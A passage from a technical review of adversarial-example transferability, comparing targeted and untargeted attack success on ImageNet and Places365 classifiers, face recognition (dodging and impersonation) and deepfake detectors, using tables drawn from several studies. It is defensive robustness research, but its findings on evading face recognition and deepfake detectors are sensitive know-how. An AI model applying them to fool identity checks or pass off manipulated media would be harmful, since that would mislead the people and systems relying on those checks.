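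They ran two targeted attacks for 10 steps at 16/255: the momentum attack with cross-entropy, and the feature distribution attack, which makes the features inside the source model resemble those of the stand-in class. Another experiment used ordinary ImageNet networks as sources. Its victims were networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Each cell below gives the share of images that received any wrong label, then the share that received the target label, both averaged over the pairs of target and stand-in.

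| Setting | Pairs | Momentum attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 classes, related (such as two kinds of vehicle) | 11 | 27.1% / 7.3% | 63.5% / 32.5% |
| 15 classes, less related | 10 | 27.1% / 5.2% | 54.5% / 21.1% |
| ImageNet → Places365, class on both lists | 8 | 58.2% / 3.1% | 88.8% / 43.7% |
| ImageNet → Places365, stand-in class | 12 | 57.6% / 2.3% | 83.7% / 26.4% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the labels fairly well. When the attacker had to use a stand-in, the feature attack's error rate fell by only 5 points, but its targeted rate fell by 17 points, or about two fifths. An untargeted attacker can use any wrong label, so it hardly matters whether the two models divide images into the same classes. A targeted attacker needs a class on the source model whose features lead the victim to predict the target class.

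Success rates varied widely around the averages. Aiming at "small vehicle" made the victim models output "large vehicle" for 65.3% of images, while aiming at "boat" did so for only 2.1%. In both cases, at least 59% of images received some wrong label. The victims often labelled unaltered boats as large vehicles, so a stand-in class can fail as a target even when its ordinary photographs are often given the desired label.

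Inkawhich and colleagues tested only the most promising pairs, which raises the targeted rates above what randomly chosen targets would give. They also stopped after 10 steps, which lowers the rates, because targeted attacks on ImageNet networks keep improving for hundreds of steps. All the error rates come from images built for the targeted goal, so an attack designed to be untargeted might have widened the gap between the error rates and the targeted rates.

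### Face recognition

A face recognition network usually turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, rather than choosing from a list of names. The system compares two embeddings, often by their cosine similarity, and reports that the photographs show the same person if the similarity is above a threshold. An untargeted attack, called dodging, alters a photograph so that it no longer matches another photograph of the same person, while a targeted attack, called impersonation, makes it match a photograph of one particular other person.

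In *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, Li and Shao (2025) measured both goals with the same networks, budget and number of steps, which few ImageNet studies do. They used 3,000 pairs of photographs, a limit of 8/255 and 10 steps. Their 12 networks form three groups of four. Each figure below is for the ordinary momentum attack, averaged over the 12 ordered pairs of networks in a group.

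| Networks in the group | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Different architectures and training losses | 70.2% | 48.3% |
| Different architectures, same training loss | 83.2% | 76.6% |
| Same architecture, different training losses | 96.1% | 80.8% |

Dodging transferred better in every group, but the gaps of 7 to 22 points are small compared with those on ImageNet. Impersonation succeeded at least 48% of the time after only 10 steps at half the usual budget, which would be remarkably high for a targeted attack on a 1,000-class network.

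One likely reason is that impersonation in this test only requires the altered face to be similar enough to one photograph, even if it resembles a third person more. On ImageNet, the target's logit has to exceed 999 others. The gap might widen against a system that searches a database for the closest match, because the altered face would then have to resemble the target more than anyone else in the database.

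#### When impersonation is easier

For one source network, MobileFace, halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 made impersonation (targeted) more successful than dodging (untargeted). The average dodging rate on three other networks fell from 90.8% to 38.6%, while the impersonation rate fell from 85.7% to 50.3%. On ImageNet, a similar cut nearly eliminates targeted transfer but leaves some untargeted transfer.

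The similarity threshold can explain a reversal like this, because raising it makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. Suppose that two photographs of one person have a similarity of 0.7 and photographs of two different people have a similarity of 0.05. With a threshold of 0.3, dodging has to lower the similarity by 0.4, while impersonation has to raise it by only 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, dodging has to lower it by only 0.2, while impersonation has to raise it by 0.45.

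Li and Shao do not report the thresholds they used to compute success rates, so this explanation remains a guess, but one of their results supports it. On MobileFace, the source model, at 4/255 with random resizing added, dodging succeeded on 92.0% of images and impersonation on 99.9%. Impersonation was slightly easier even without transfer. Plotting both rates against the threshold would show how much of the gap in face recognition depends on it.

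#### Matching two people at once

T can also exceed U in face recognition, because an image that succeeds at impersonation can fail at dodging. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2024) points out that one photograph can match two different people. It reports that most altered images that achieved impersonation on an unseen network still matched the attacker's own face.

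This is unsurprising given the geometry of the embeddings. Suppose the embeddings of two people are at right angles, with a similarity of 0, and the match threshold is 0.3. An embedding with a similarity of 0.3 to the second person can still have a similarity of 0.95 to the first, because 0.3² + 0.95² is about 1. Impersonating the second person therefore takes only a small turn from the first person's embedding, much smaller than the turn needed for dodging.

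Zhou and colleagues argue that an attacker usually wants to pass as someone else without leaving evidence of who did it. Adding the losses for these two goals together did not work well, because gains on one came at the expense of the other. This trade-off never arises on ImageNet, because giving a picture the target label always removes the true one.

Impersonation rates should also be compared with a baseline, which is how often unaltered faces already pass as the person to be impersonated. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which describes an attack with no l-infinity limit, reports baselines from 0.8% to 13.6% across four networks and two sets of photographs, with an average of 4.3%. The corresponding baseline on ImageNet with random targets is about 0.1% at most. A low impersonation rate on a network with a high baseline may therefore reflect the network's ordinary mistakes more than the attack.

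### Deepfake detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, found that attacks on deepfake detectors often transfer poorly. A detector has only two labels, authentic and manipulated, so untargeted and targeted attacks have the same goal. The poor transfer suggests that the number of wrong labels is not the only obstacle to targeted transfer. If it were, attacks on detectors should transfer about as well as untargeted attacks do on other classifiers.

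They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of manipulated images. Pretraining, the general training a network receives before its final task, used either ImageNet or face recognition. For each detector, they altered 2,000 manipulated images, within a limit of 8/255, so that it would classify them as authentic. They tested the altered images on the other 59 detectors, counting only those that the tested detector had identified as manipulated before the attack.

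The study used AutoAttack, a standard collection of methods for testing robustness, and CW-EOT, which pushes the image some distance past the source detector's decision boundary and averages over small rotations, shifts and changes in size. Both attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images on the source detector, but their average success rates on other detectors were only 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. Transfer can thus be rare even when there is only one wrong label.

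The detectors' training probably contributes to these low rates. Many of them were trained on a single type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and may rely on traces that only this type leaves. They separated authentic from manipulated images well on that type but much less well on a mixture of types. ImageNet networks are all trained on the same task with the same photographs, so they presumably have more in common.

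The 60 detectors cover every combination of the properties, so Mamede and colleagues could compare source and victim pairs that share one property with pairs that do not, while holding the other properties fixed. The table gives the increase in success rate, in percentage points, when source and victim share each property.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
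| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Manipulated images used in training | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight increases are statistically significant. An identical architecture mattered most for AutoAttack, while shared pretraining and training images mattered most for CW-EOT. The best source model therefore depends on the attack as well as the victim.

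If similar effects hold for ordinary photographs, they would help explain why commercial services resist attacks that work on research networks. Nearly every ImageNet benchmark uses source and victim models with the same training data, and that alone improved CW-EOT's result by 19 points. Repeating the controlled experiment on object classifiers, with both targeted and untargeted attacks, would show whether shared training data helps targeted attacks more, which can't be tested on two-class detectors.

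The detectors were vulnerable even though average transfer was low. Mamede and colleagues also counted an image as a success if any adversarial version of it, made with either attack and any permitted source, fooled the victim. They excluded sources with the victim's architecture and sources whose training data contained all of the victim's manipulated images. The average success rate was still 64.5%. This is an upper bound for an attacker without feedback, who would not know which version to submit.

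The experiment tests only attacks that change a detector's output from manipulated to authentic. The opposite attack could transfer at a different rate, because a detector's threshold may lie closer to typical images of one class than of the other. The study also trained only one detector per combination, so it cannot separate the effect of a property from chance differences between detectors as well as repeated runs would.
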